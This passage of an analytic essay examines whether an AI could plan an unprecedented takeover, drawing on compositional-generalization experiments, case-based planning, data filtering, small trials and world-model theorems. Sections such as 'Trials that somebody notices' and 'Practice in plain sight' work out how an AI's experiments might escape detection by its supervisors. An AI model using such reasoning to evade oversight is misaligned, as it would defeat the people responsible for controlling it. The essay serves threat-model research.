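The ordinary software that runs a language model as an agent, called a harness, can also divide a task into pieces, so composition doesn't have to happen inside the neural network. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses that keep a long document outside the model's view. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and sends each piece, with a simple question, to a fresh copy of the model. Each copy therefore sees only a short, familiar problem, even if the whole task is unlike anything in training.

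This approach applies the reply's central idea. Models trained on short tasks in such a harness also did well on tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the same models without a harness improved less. Some of what they learned also carried over to new subjects. For example, a model that had practiced finding texts in a similar writing style became better at finding similar mathematics problems.

Their most revealing experiment chained unrelated tasks together. They collected 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time, then drew four at random and showed the model each task only after it had solved the one before. If accumulating error were the only difficulty, the model should have finished all four about 90% of the time (0.975⁴), but it did so only 55.2% of the time. It worked through the tasks in one growing record, and by the third or fourth task that record looked unlike anything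 it had trained on. So earlier steps of a plan can interfere with later ones through the agent's own history, even when the steps don't interact in the world.

The researchers then trained the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself. The success rate rose to 77.5%. Instructing the model to do this, without training, lowered the rate to 47.2%.

For harder tasks, however, the researchers had another AI system study examples of each kind of task, find a way to divide it up, and construct practice problems that called for the same division. Training on those problems raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 46.1% to 58.5%, while reinforcement learning on short tasks that did not share the benchmarks' structure raised it only to 48.5%. The pieces were familiar once the system had found the right way to divide the task, and for a plan without precedent, finding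 that division may be most of the work.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in training explain much of the disagreement. In *OMEGA*, and in the half of He and colleagues' experiment that went badly, the models were trained only on the parts. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, they were trained on some combinations and then tested on others. Combining parts seems to be a skill that models can learn but don't acquire automatically by learning the parts.

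The results of Yuan and colleagues still conflict with those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, since both used reinforcement learning on combinations. The most likely explanation is that training started with combinations of different lengths. Yuan's model was trained on short combinations before it was given chains of more than two functions, while Krishnamurthy's started with chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what sometimes succeeds. If a model completes such a chain once in a thousand attempts and gets eight attempts at each, more than 99% of the chains will produce no success to learn from. A few two-part examples may have been enough to start the learning. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both methods on the same task.

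"From nothing" is also hard to define for a model that has already been trained on much of the internet. Before any training on Countdown, Park's models could already write expressions of the form that the researchers later held out, but they hardly ever used it for the right puzzle. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found something similar with commands such as "jump twice and turn left". When models trained to imitate examples made mistakes, they tended to fall back on familiar combinations. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency, but it mostly improved the model's first answer. Given many attempts, the imitation-trained models found the right answer about as often as the models trained with reinforcement learning. In such cases the training taught the model *when* to use a combination that it could already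 produce.

In the takeover debate, an advanced AI would be closer to the models that had practiced other whole sequences than to those that had practiced only isolated parts, because its training text describes many whole projects and its developers train it on long tasks from beginning to end. This favors the critics. But He and colleagues found that models that had practiced whole sequences improved only modestly on new tasks that also needed an unfamiliar skill, so the reply still depends on the steps being familiar.

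These training experiments all used fairly small models, mostly with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The newest systems, which have proved long-open theorems in mathematics, presumably combine steps much better. So the failures are poor evidence of what the best AI can't do, but more useful for showing which kinds of combination are difficult.

### What would settle it for long plans

None of these tests closely resembles a long plan in the real world. Most of the tasks have a definite answer that a program can check, and mistakes do no lasting damage. The effects of each step are fixed, so 8/3 has the same value whatever the model did earlier. In Zhang's chains, the tasks don't affect each other.

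In a better test, researchers would first measure how reliably an agent performs each of a set of steps in its usual circumstances. They would then build long projects from those steps, perhaps in a simulated company or a large software system, and check that no similar project appears in the training data. The agent would get one attempt, and some of its steps would be irreversible. Multiplying the reliabilities of the steps gives the expected success rate if accumulating error were the only obstacle. As with the chain of four tasks, the important result would be how the actual success rate compares with the expected one.

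The projects should come in three versions. In the first, the steps would not affect each other. In the second, they would interfere in ways that an agent could work out from the known effects of each step, as with the blocks. In the third and hardest, they would interact in ways that no one could infer from the steps separately, as with the two innocent questions that together bring the police. If agents did as well as expected on the first two versions but failed on the third, familiar steps would be enough for some unprecedented plans, and the remaining question would be how many interactions of the third kind a takeover contains. If agents failed even on the second version, the skeptic would have a strong case against this reply.

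To find out whether the agents had simulated anything, researchers would also have to interfere with the agents' predictions, for example by preventing them from reasoning in writing or altering their internal representations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network. If an agent still avoided the bad interactions after losing its ability to predict them, it would be relying on general rules, but if it started building its towers in the wrong order, it would have needed foresight.

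## The reply that foresight can be copied from human writing

According to step 3 of the skeptic's argument, an agent in a new situation has to predict the results of untried actions. Some critics agree that somebody has to make these predictions but see no reason it must be the agent. For thousands of years people have worked out what would happen if a general split his army or a usurper spared his rivals. They have recorded many of the answers in histories, books on strategy, war-game reports and reviews of what went wrong in operations they ran. Novelists and AI risk researchers have described imaginary takeovers step by step. An AI trained on all this might behave as if it had foresight, just as a hiker with a guidebook can know to avoid a valley in spring without knowing about snowmelt.

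Some critics go further and claim that any plan a person could devise without new experiments is in the training text or follows from it. That may be true, but the AI would still have to work out any plan that only follows from the text, just as mathematicians had to find proofs for the theorems that follow from Euclid's axioms. Working out the plan may take the foresight that skeptics think the AI lacks.

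### What a reader can borrow

Borrowing a whole plan, as Pizarro did when he followed Cortés's example, saves a reader the most thought. But a whole plan also depends on the most circumstances, any of which may differ the next time.

A rule of cause and effect is smaller and applies to more situations. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli argues that a ruler who gains power with the nobles' help will find it harder to keep than one who gains it with the people's help, because the nobles think themselves his equals. The reason is as useful as the rule because it lets a reader guess where the rule will fail.

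A reader can also borrow a list of what tends to go wrong. Sun Tzu names five dangerous faults in a general, including recklessness, cowardice and a quick temper. An airliner's emergency checklist is more useful because it pairs each problem with a response. The crew only has to recognize the problem, without having to predict it or work out what would happen if they ignored it.

Clausewitz distrusted recipes for war, and it is harder to copy foresight from his best-known idea, "friction", his term for the countless small mishaps that make simple plans difficult. A reader who takes friction seriously will leave some slack in a plan, but still won't know which mishaps will happen.

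Fiction and AI-risk scenarios also don't show whether a plan would work. A coup in a thriller succeeds because the author wants it to. People who write AI-risk scenarios usually try to be realistic, but nobody has carried out their plans, so an AI that copies their predictions also copies their mistakes.

### Adapting an old recipe

The agent has to adapt whatever it borrows to a new situation. Researchers in automated planning studied this problem as case-based planning long before language models existed. Kristian Hammond's *CHEF* describes a program that created new Szechwan dishes by changing recipes it already had.

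In a well-known example, CHEF had to produce a recipe for stir-fried beef and broccoli. It retrieved the closest recipe in its memory, for beef with green beans, and replaced the beans with broccoli. Then it tested the new recipe in a simulated kitchen, and the broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced this to the liquid that beef gives off as it fries. It used this explanation to find a general repair, separating steps that interfere with each other, and changed the recipe to fry the beef and broccoli separately. It stored the repaired recipe with the features that had predicted the problem, so it could avoid soggy vegetables the next time it planned a stir-fry of meat and vegetables.

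The explanation matters because the same bad result can need different repairs depending on its cause. Hammond pointed out in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* that the method also works on plans whose faults are found before anyone runs them.

The green-bean recipe contained no warning about liquid, because the beans had turned out well enough despite it. CHEF found the problem by using its rules about cooking, which are a small world model. So even a program that borrowed nearly all of its plan needed counterfactual simulation for the one ingredient it changed. It could have skipped the simulation if somebody had written down that broccoli goes soggy in meat juice. Borrowed text can therefore replace foresight about a change only if some author has already considered that change or a very similar one.

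### When an old plan saves no work

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that changing an old plan is not guaranteed to be less work than making a new one. Their simple model of planning describes actions with the same kind of lists that planning programs use for the three blocks. A problem consists of the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end.

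If a fast method could repair any plan when its goal grows by one fact, it could also be used to plan quickly from scratch. For a goal of ten facts, a planner could start with the empty plan, which achieves an empty goal, then add the facts one at a time and repair the plan after each. If any repair were impossible, the full goal would be impossible too. Otherwise, ten fast repairs would produce a complete plan. But planning in this model is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists.

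Nebel and Koehler also showed that reusing a plan can be strictly harder than making a new one if the planner is "conservative", meaning that it tries to keep as many of the old steps as possible. For some kinds of problem, making a new plan is fast, but finding the plan that keeps the most old steps is NP-complete, so probably slow. This holds even when the old and new problems start from the same situation and their goals differ by a single fact.

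Before repairing an old plan, the planner also has to decide which object in the old case corresponds to which object in the new one. There are 40,320 ways to pair up eight blocks with eight others, and about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair up twenty with twenty. Finding the best match is NP-hard in general. In a blocks world with several towers, searching for the best old plan can therefore take longer than making a new one. Similarly, a manager who has read about a famous merger and wants to repeat it has to decide who in her own company corresponds to the founder who nearly wrecked it, and there may be no such person or several.

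These are worst-case results, and Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in many practical cases. Factories, for example, reuse production plans successfully because similar products need similar steps. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) reports that reuse with a library of tens of thousands of cases performed well compared with planning from scratch on problems with up to 140 blocks.

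Not all planners reuse plans conservatively, either. Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), in *Case-based planning*, describe programs that store the reasoning behind an old plan and replay that reasoning in a new situation. In several experiments, these programs solved problems faster than the ordinary planners they ran on. A later analysis showed that they don't meet the conservative condition, so the proof that reuse can be harder doesn't apply to them. The weaker result, that reuse has no guaranteed advantage, doesn't depend on that condition. If reasoning recorded in human writing helps in the same way, an after-action review that explains why a commander chose a route should be more useful to an AI than a chronicle that records only the route.

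The theorem has a more basic limit as evidence in the takeover debate, because Nebel and Koehler's planner already knows every effect of every action. An old plan can save it only computation. The skeptic objects that an AI doesn't know what untried actions will do. For such an AI, a book is valuable for its information about effects, which the theorem doesn't measure. The theorem does undermine the assumption that once an AI has a precedent, the rest is easy.

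### What the books leave out

Much skill is never written down. Clausewitz compared theorists of war to a swimming teacher who demonstrates the strokes on dry land. This is a serious objection where the work is physical or depends on sensing how the people in a room are reacting. It is weaker for software, where the code and error messages are themselves text, and an AI can practice during reinforcement learning even if it got the plan from a book.

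The written record is also biased towards memorable successes. Suppose that 100 people attempt something bold and 10 succeed. Chroniclers write about 9 of the successes, but only 9 of the 90 failures. A reader then finds 18 cases, half of them successful, and concludes that the chance of success is one in two when it is one in ten. A careful reader can correct for this, but only with some idea of how many failures went unrecorded. Accident reports and bankruptcy cases help because people write them when things go wrong, and CHEF's memory of its own failures was useful for the same reason. There are far fewer such reports on failed conspiracies, because conspirators tend to avoid keeping records.

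Conditions also change. Machiavelli admired the citizen armies of ancient Rome and organized a militia for Florence, but it collapsed when experienced Spanish troops attacked Prato in 1512. He knew the Roman texts about as well as anyone alive, so the failure suggests that thorough reading doesn't guarantee good judgment about whether an old lesson still applies. The best answer to this objection is that an AI could compare hundreds of accounts and keep the rules that held under many conditions. But that wouldn't help with a condition that no earlier case contained, such as the AI's own existence.

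Defenders can also read all of these books, so a published trick may be one that they already expect.

### Removing knowledge from the training text

If models copy what they know from text, then removing the text should remove the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that might be relevant to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about one document in twelve. On questions where the model couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss in unrelated subjects, and they strongly resisted relearning the material over 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens.

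This supports the idea that such knowledge comes from particular texts. But it counts against the stronger claim that a model trained on human writing effectively has whatever follows from that writing, because these models could not fill the gap using the remaining biology. That evidence is limited, since the models were small and hadn't learned to reason at length, and some of the missing facts were experimental results that reasoning alone could not supply.

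The filtered models did well again when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search engine can therefore use knowledge that its training didn't include. But the test only required the models to find an answer in a passage, which is easier than adapting a plan or noticing that the broccoli will go soggy.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Strategic knowledge is probably in between. The details of a particular siege may appear in a few books, but the idea of setting one's rivals against each other turns up in novels, sports reports and office gossip, and it's hard to imagine a filter that removes it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that even with narrower subjects, unwanted passages often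 sit inside harmless documents. Developers can make relearning harder still by combining filtering with training that suppresses the knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi did this with medical knowledge in *DETER* (2026), a model with a billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one as it did after filtering alone.

### Reconstructing what nobody wrote down

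Models can sometimes infer a fact that no single training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place given a label such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from that place. When the researchers asked the model to identify the place without reasoning in writing, it named the right city, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical food of the country.

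This looks like the ability an AI would need to assemble a plan from scattered hints, but the hints were unusually good. For each hidden city, the model saw about 5,000 hints, all in the same form and all about the one thing it had to infer. In another task, it learned hidden arithmetic functions from examples. It could define most of the simple ones, but when it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the researchers' baseline by only six percentage points. Someone adapting a plan has to combine inferred facts all the time. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, though, and current models are much stronger than either.

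Research on "unlearning" tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that supposedly removed facts often come back when a model is asked about them indirectly. This does not show that the models reconstructed the facts, because they had already learned them and may simply have remembered them.

A model can also deduce some removed facts from those it retains. If unlearning removes the fact that Ann is Carl's grandmother but leaves the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, the model can still work out the removed fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model retains. Family relations follow a few fixed, well-known rules. No similar rules connect the outcomes of past coups to the outcome of a new one, so success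 at this kind of deduction is weak evidence that a model could predict how a new coup would turn out.

### Testing borrowed strategy

Games and simulated businesses test the question more directly, because a player has to use what it has learned over many moves. Meta's program Cicero, from 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It learned partly from records of human games, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game in an online league. But opponents can exploit a player that relies on imitation alone, so its designers also had Cicero predict what the other players would do and choose its moves accordingly. Its success is evidence that copied experience is useful, but not that it can replace foresight.

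In Vending-Bench, a test that the company Andon Labs published in 2025, language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The best model earned more on average than a human tester, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after it misread when a delivery would arrive. The models had plenty of textbook knowledge about ordering stock and setting prices. They had more trouble tracking how their own plans were going, which they couldn't have learned from any book. Newer models have done much better, but we can't tell from such scores how much of the improvement comes from reading and how much from practice or foresight.

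A cleaner test would use a model that can't have read about the outcome. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1929 doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events, so researchers have trained models only on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens published before 1930. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for science, in which an AI gets everything people knew before a breakthrough and has to make the breakthrough itself.

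The same method could test whether foresight is copied from human writing. Researchers could describe the start of a later campaign or business venture to such a model and ask what each option would lead to. They would then ask again with an account of a similar earlier case, and a third time with the reasons behind the earlier decisions. The model would be copying if the accounts improved its predictions only where the two cases matched closely, but adapting what it had read if it also predicted where the old plan would fail in the new case.

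Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives a reason to expect trouble with the harder version. He argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for forming new explanations, such as Einstein's general relativity. Recent AI proofs of long-open conjectures are consistent with his argument, because he counts proof as deduction. If he is right, an AI could repair a borrowed plan that fails for a known reason, as CHEF did with its rules of cooking, but not one that fails for a reason nobody has described. It is unclear how much that would hinder a takeover, since most plans fail for ordinary reasons that don't take a new theory like general relativity to explain.

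## The reply that small trials can replace foresight

An agent that can't predict or look up what an untried action will do may still be able to try it and see. Some critics think this is enough to defeat step 3 of the skeptic's argument. They imagine an AI that practices parts of its plan in *small trials*, which are attempts that use few resources and risk little, made to learn what works. The AI keeps what works, drops the rest and gradually raises the scale. It could then reach an unprecedented result that it never predicted.

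People have used small trials in place of foresight. Farmers in ancient Mexico turned teosinte, a wild grass with about ten hard kernels to an ear, into maize, which has hundreds. None of them could have pictured a modern cornfield, but they kept seed from the plants they liked best, sowed it, and repeated the process for thousands of years.

Testing steps one at a time can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Guessing a whole twenty-step plan at random, with four options at each step, would take about 1.1 trillion attempts. An agent that can test each step separately and immediately see whether it chose correctly needs at most 80 attempts, four per step, and 50 on average.

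Governments often proceed by small steps too. Lindblom's *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959) describes an administrator who has to deal with inflation. He could list everything society values, outline every possible policy and compare them all using economic theory, which would take an enormous amount of work. Or he could aim for level prices and consider only the few policies that occur to him, judging them by how similar small steps turned out before. Muddling through still involves prediction, but only about steps much like those people have already taken.

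The reply is about learning from one attempt to the next. Noticing and correcting a mistake during an attempt is a different ability, and an agent could have either without the other.

### Cheap failures and clear results

Small trials can replace foresight only when failure does little harm, the results are informative, and success on a small scale carries over to full scale. Breeding maize by trial and error worked because the farmer lost little from a poor plant, he could see which plants were better, and seed that did well in a small plot also did well in a field.

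In computer security, an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a defense stops 93% of attacks. If an attacker can try ten times without consequences and the attempts are independent, he has a 52% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰). If the first failure locks him out for good, his chance is 7%. Trials are also less useful when opponents change their defenses after each failure, because the next trial then tests something different. Some actions can't be tried on a small scale at all. For example, a company can't announce a merger to only a tenth of its shareholders to see how they react.

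Trials help only if the agent can tell what they show, however easy they are to run. If the twenty-step agent finds out only whether the whole sequence worked, it is back to 1.1 trillion attempts. Chance can also hide whether one method is better than another. If an old method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 55%, an experimenter needs roughly 1,600 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the new method raised the success rate from 10% to 90%, a handful of trials would be enough. So trial and error finds large improvements much more easily than small ones, and a long plan may depend on many small ones.

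### A bridge that was steady with 150 people

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed so much from side to side under the crowds. Engineers then had people walk on one span in growing numbers. The bridge stayed fairly steady until there were about 160 of them, and then a few more made it sway strongly.

People on a swaying bridge adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge slightly further in the direction it is already moving. Let N be the number of walkers, k the strength of the push each one adds, and c the bridge's damping, the friction that makes a sway die out. A small sway dies out as long as

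> N × k < c

and grows once N × k is larger than c. Trials with 50, 100 and 150 people would all have gone well, and an agent that simply kept what worked would have sent 200 people across next.

The small trials did contain a warning, but an agent that recorded only whether everyone got across would have missed it. Each walker cancels the same amount of damping, so a sway takes about twice as long to die out with 80 people on the bridge as with none. An engineer who timed this could have estimated the threshold without going near it. She would have needed the formula, or at least the suspicion that damping mattered, and that is already a small world model.

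### Trials that somebody notices

The skeptics who think parts of a takeover can't be computed in advance expect the necessary experiments to slow an AI down and expose it. The AI may need equipment, premises, staff and a cover story, whereas it might act within days if it could work everything out in advance. Each trial also gives somebody another chance to ask questions. These skeptics suggest that people could watch for such experiments with the help of other AIs.

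If each trial has a chance p of being noticed, and the trials are independent, then

> chance that nobody notices any of n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each trial has a 5% chance of being noticed, 20 trials all go unnoticed 36% of the time, and 50 trials only 8% of the time. The twenty-step plan needed an average of 50 trials even with perfectly clear results.

Nobody knows the real value of p, and the trials may not be independent. Suppose half of all such projects take place where nobody is watching, and the other half where each trial has a 10% chance of being noticed. The average chance per trial is still 5%, but now 56% of projects with 20 trials go unnoticed. Detection can also be more likely than independence implies, since an auditor who ignores one odd payment may investigate the fifth.

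*Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives historical examples of how long experiments take. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful airplane, and the first mass-produced one appeared 23 years later. The essay predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years to stop depending on human labor, because people would have to carry out its experiments until then. That seems too long as a general estimate. Some of the essay's cases include decades when few people were working on the problem, as one commenter points out about submarines. Automation may also shorten the wait. Semafor forecast in July 2026 that robots would let biology labs run experiments around the clock, with AI using the results of each experiment to choose the next.

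### Practice in plain sight

The detection arithmetic assumes that anyone who sees a trial will recognize it as part of a plot. But much of the practice could be ordinary work. An AI that manages projects, negotiates contracts and repairs software for its employer gets thousands of trials at these tasks, and the employer pays for them. *Contra EY* itself describes a future in which an AI spends decades persuading people to let it run complex experiments that supposedly raise living standards. Another commenter thinks secrecy might slow an AI's research a great deal, but that with human cooperation the AI would do research faster than humans do.

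This is a good answer for skills that have a legitimate use. It is weaker for skills that don't, such as evading the AI's human supervisors, because the supervisors are looking for that kind of practice.

Many copies of an AI could also divide the trials among themselves. This saves time but doesn't make the trials less noticeable. If fifty copies each run one trial with an independent 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that none is noticed is only about 8%. Running the trials all at once also means that no copy can use the others' results to design a better trial.

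An AI could reduce the number of real trials by practicing in simulation or by choosing its experiments well. Researchers have tested both.

### How well AI chooses experiments

According to *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research and personal learning, progress depends on how many experiments someone runs, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the choosing and the learning separately from skill at carrying out experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The AI being tested described an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the AI then designed the next one. This continued until the AI had used 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours had passed. Twenty-four human experts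 worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

The main measure is how much computing the model and the expert each need to reach the same score. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For the best models, this efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

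If the same advantage applied to the number of trials, a project that takes an expert 50 trials would take the AI about 22. If each trial had a 5% chance of being noticed, the project would go unnoticed about a third of the time instead of 8%. So choosing better experiments weakens the skeptics' objection considerably but doesn't remove it.

The newest models reach a good result much sooner than before, but the final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration.

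Clear feedback also seemed to matter. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the problems so that the AI no longer knew how its work would be scored. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the AI because the experts could see how they would be scored. But a drop is what one would expect if trial and error depends on informative results. Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, which the best human experts did at the start.

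Part of the AI's efficiency may come from foresight, since an agent that can predict the result of an experiment doesn't have to run it. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between assuming the score would be the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. When they made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out no improvement. This suggests that trials and foresight are partly interchangeable, so an agent with better foresight needs fewer trials.

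Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found less impressive judgment when models had to choose before seeing any results. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. Their top choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiment that AI auditors later valued most, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than taking the first experiment the model wrote down. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other. One plausible explanation for the difference is that current models gain more from adjusting to results than from foreseeing them, as the reply requires.

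Both studies concern experiments on computers, where a failure wastes only some electricity. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that a program can usually score in under ten minutes, whereas it takes longer to find out whether a political alliance will hold.

### Practice in artificial worlds

Outsiders can't see an AI practice in simulation, and failure there has almost no consequences. Building a simulator of a whole takeover would require the foresight the AI lacks, but simulators for many parts of a plan are easy to build. A copy of a website, for example, doesn't have to predict anything that nobody has seen.

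Several results from 2026 show that practice in simulated environments carries over to real tasks, at least partly. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent that practiced on imitations of four well-known websites, including GitHub and the recipe site Allrecipes, and then did better on the real sites. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a language model simulated about 4,000 practice environments for everyday office tasks, a kind of setting it had not been trained to simulate. Practice there raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0.

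Practice helps more when it closely resembles the real task. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares practice on artificial websites checked for faults with practice on unchecked ones. The improved training raised success by 14.2 and 16.5 percentage points on two outside benchmarks structured like the practice sites, and by 6.2 points on a third, less similar benchmark. In robotics, where simulators leave out much of the physical world, *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports that a robot trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task, and no real ones, succeeded in 35% of its real attempts.

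An agent that practices for long enough may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of building language models. Testing every proposal could have taken 25,600 training runs and cost over $16 million, so they had another language model predict the results, initially using records of 100 real experiments. Training then favored proposals that the predictor overrated. When the predictor's records stayed fixed, its rankings eventually became worse than random. The researchers largely prevented this by periodically running the proposals it rated highest and adding the real results to its records. With these corrections, a fairly small model learned to make better proposals on new tasks than GPT-6 Sol, a much stronger general model.

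Simulated practice can therefore replace most real trials, but probably not all. The agent still needs to run the real trials it is most optimistic about, and in a secret project those might be the most conspicuous.

### When the real attempt comes only once

All of these tests let the AI fail. In TasteVal, a model could run one bad experiment after another because only its chosen submission counted. The robot's 35% success rate would give it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but a 35% chance if it could act only once.

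Practice can improve the odds of such an action, as test flights did before the Moon landing. But judging whether the practice was similar enough to the real action requires a prediction about something untried. An agent could gamble without making that prediction, and it would succeed if the full-scale action happened to work like the trials, but fail if a threshold between the two scales changed the outcome.

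Critics may answer that a plan doesn't need a single decisive action. If people give an AI slightly more responsibility every year, each step is only a little larger than the last. Gradual growth doesn't remove thresholds, since the crowd on the Millennium Bridge also grew one person at a time. But an agent would cross a threshold by a small margin, as the engineers did on the bridge. The small margin helps only if the agent can still reverse its last step, as the engineers could by telling everyone to stop walking when the bridge began to sway.

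## The reply that capable agents already contain a model of the world

Copied foresight and small trials both let an AI manage without predicting much itself. Other critics agree with the skeptic that an agent in a new situation has to predict the effects of its actions. They reject step 4 because, unlike LeCun, they think capable AI systems can already make such predictions.

Part of their case is mathematical. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks, an observer can work out how its surroundings behave from its choices alone. The rest comes from tests of how well language models predict.

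### The world, the goals and the agent

The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions available. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or to take a certain action there. Goals can form sequences, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. They can also offer alternatives, such as either repairing a machine in a series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault, for a maintenance robot. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

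The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 40% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 36% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them. It assumes nothing about the agent's design or training, so it also covers agents trained by model-free methods.

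### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a researcher wants to find out what an agent has learned about the lever that delivers food eight times in ten. She gives the agent the goal of pulling the lever ten times and getting food either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. The agent can't influence whether the lever delivers food, so its best choice is the more probable alternative.

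| r | Food at most r times | Food more than r times | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | more than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | at most 8 |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | at most 9 |

As the researcher raises r, a perfect agent switches sides when r reaches 8. She divides 8 by 10 and gets 0.8, the true probability, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a number. If she does the same for every state, action and result, she recovers the whole world model.

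An imperfect agent makes the estimate less accurate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could commit to "more than 8", because its 38% chance of success is more than half the other alternative's 62%. It would then switch at 9, and the researcher would estimate 0.9. Longer goals reduce the problem, since over many pulls the share that deliver food is nearly always close to 0.8, and few values of r give the two alternatives nearly equal chances of success.

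Richens and colleagues proved that for goals of depth n greater than 1,

> error in the estimate of P ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the error is at most √0.0111, or about 0.11. The researcher would know only that the true probability is between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, she would need an agent that can handle goals more than 5,500 subgoals deep.

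Longer goals can make up for a higher failure rate, however. The same guarantee of 0.11 holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it meets that standard on goals of depth 451. So an agent that achieves very long goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still contain a fairly accurate model.

The method can also work when the agent falls short of the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the method's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

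The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, the same n and δ allow an error of 0.0067, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or overestimate its probability nearly eightfold. A long plan might fail because of such an event, for instance if a clerk checks a signature that nobody usually checks.

### Agents that want only immediate results

A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be achieved immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, no method can recover any useful information about P from its choices. To pull the better of two levers, an agent has to know which one is better but not by how much. It would choose the same lever whether the chances of success were 80% and 50% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that remains optimal whatever value P takes, so its behavior can't reveal P.

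As the skeptic claims, an agent could therefore act well without a world model on tasks with immediate results, but it could not do well across many long tasks without one.

### Why both sides can use the theorem

The theorem shows that competence across many long goals implies a recoverable model of the world. But it doesn't show that any existing AI has that competence, and a skeptic can use it to argue that an AI without an accurate world model can't be competent across many long goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to do well at a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. They also see the result as a reason to build agents with explicit world models, as LeCun is doing. So the theorem supports something close to step 3 but doesn't settle step 4.

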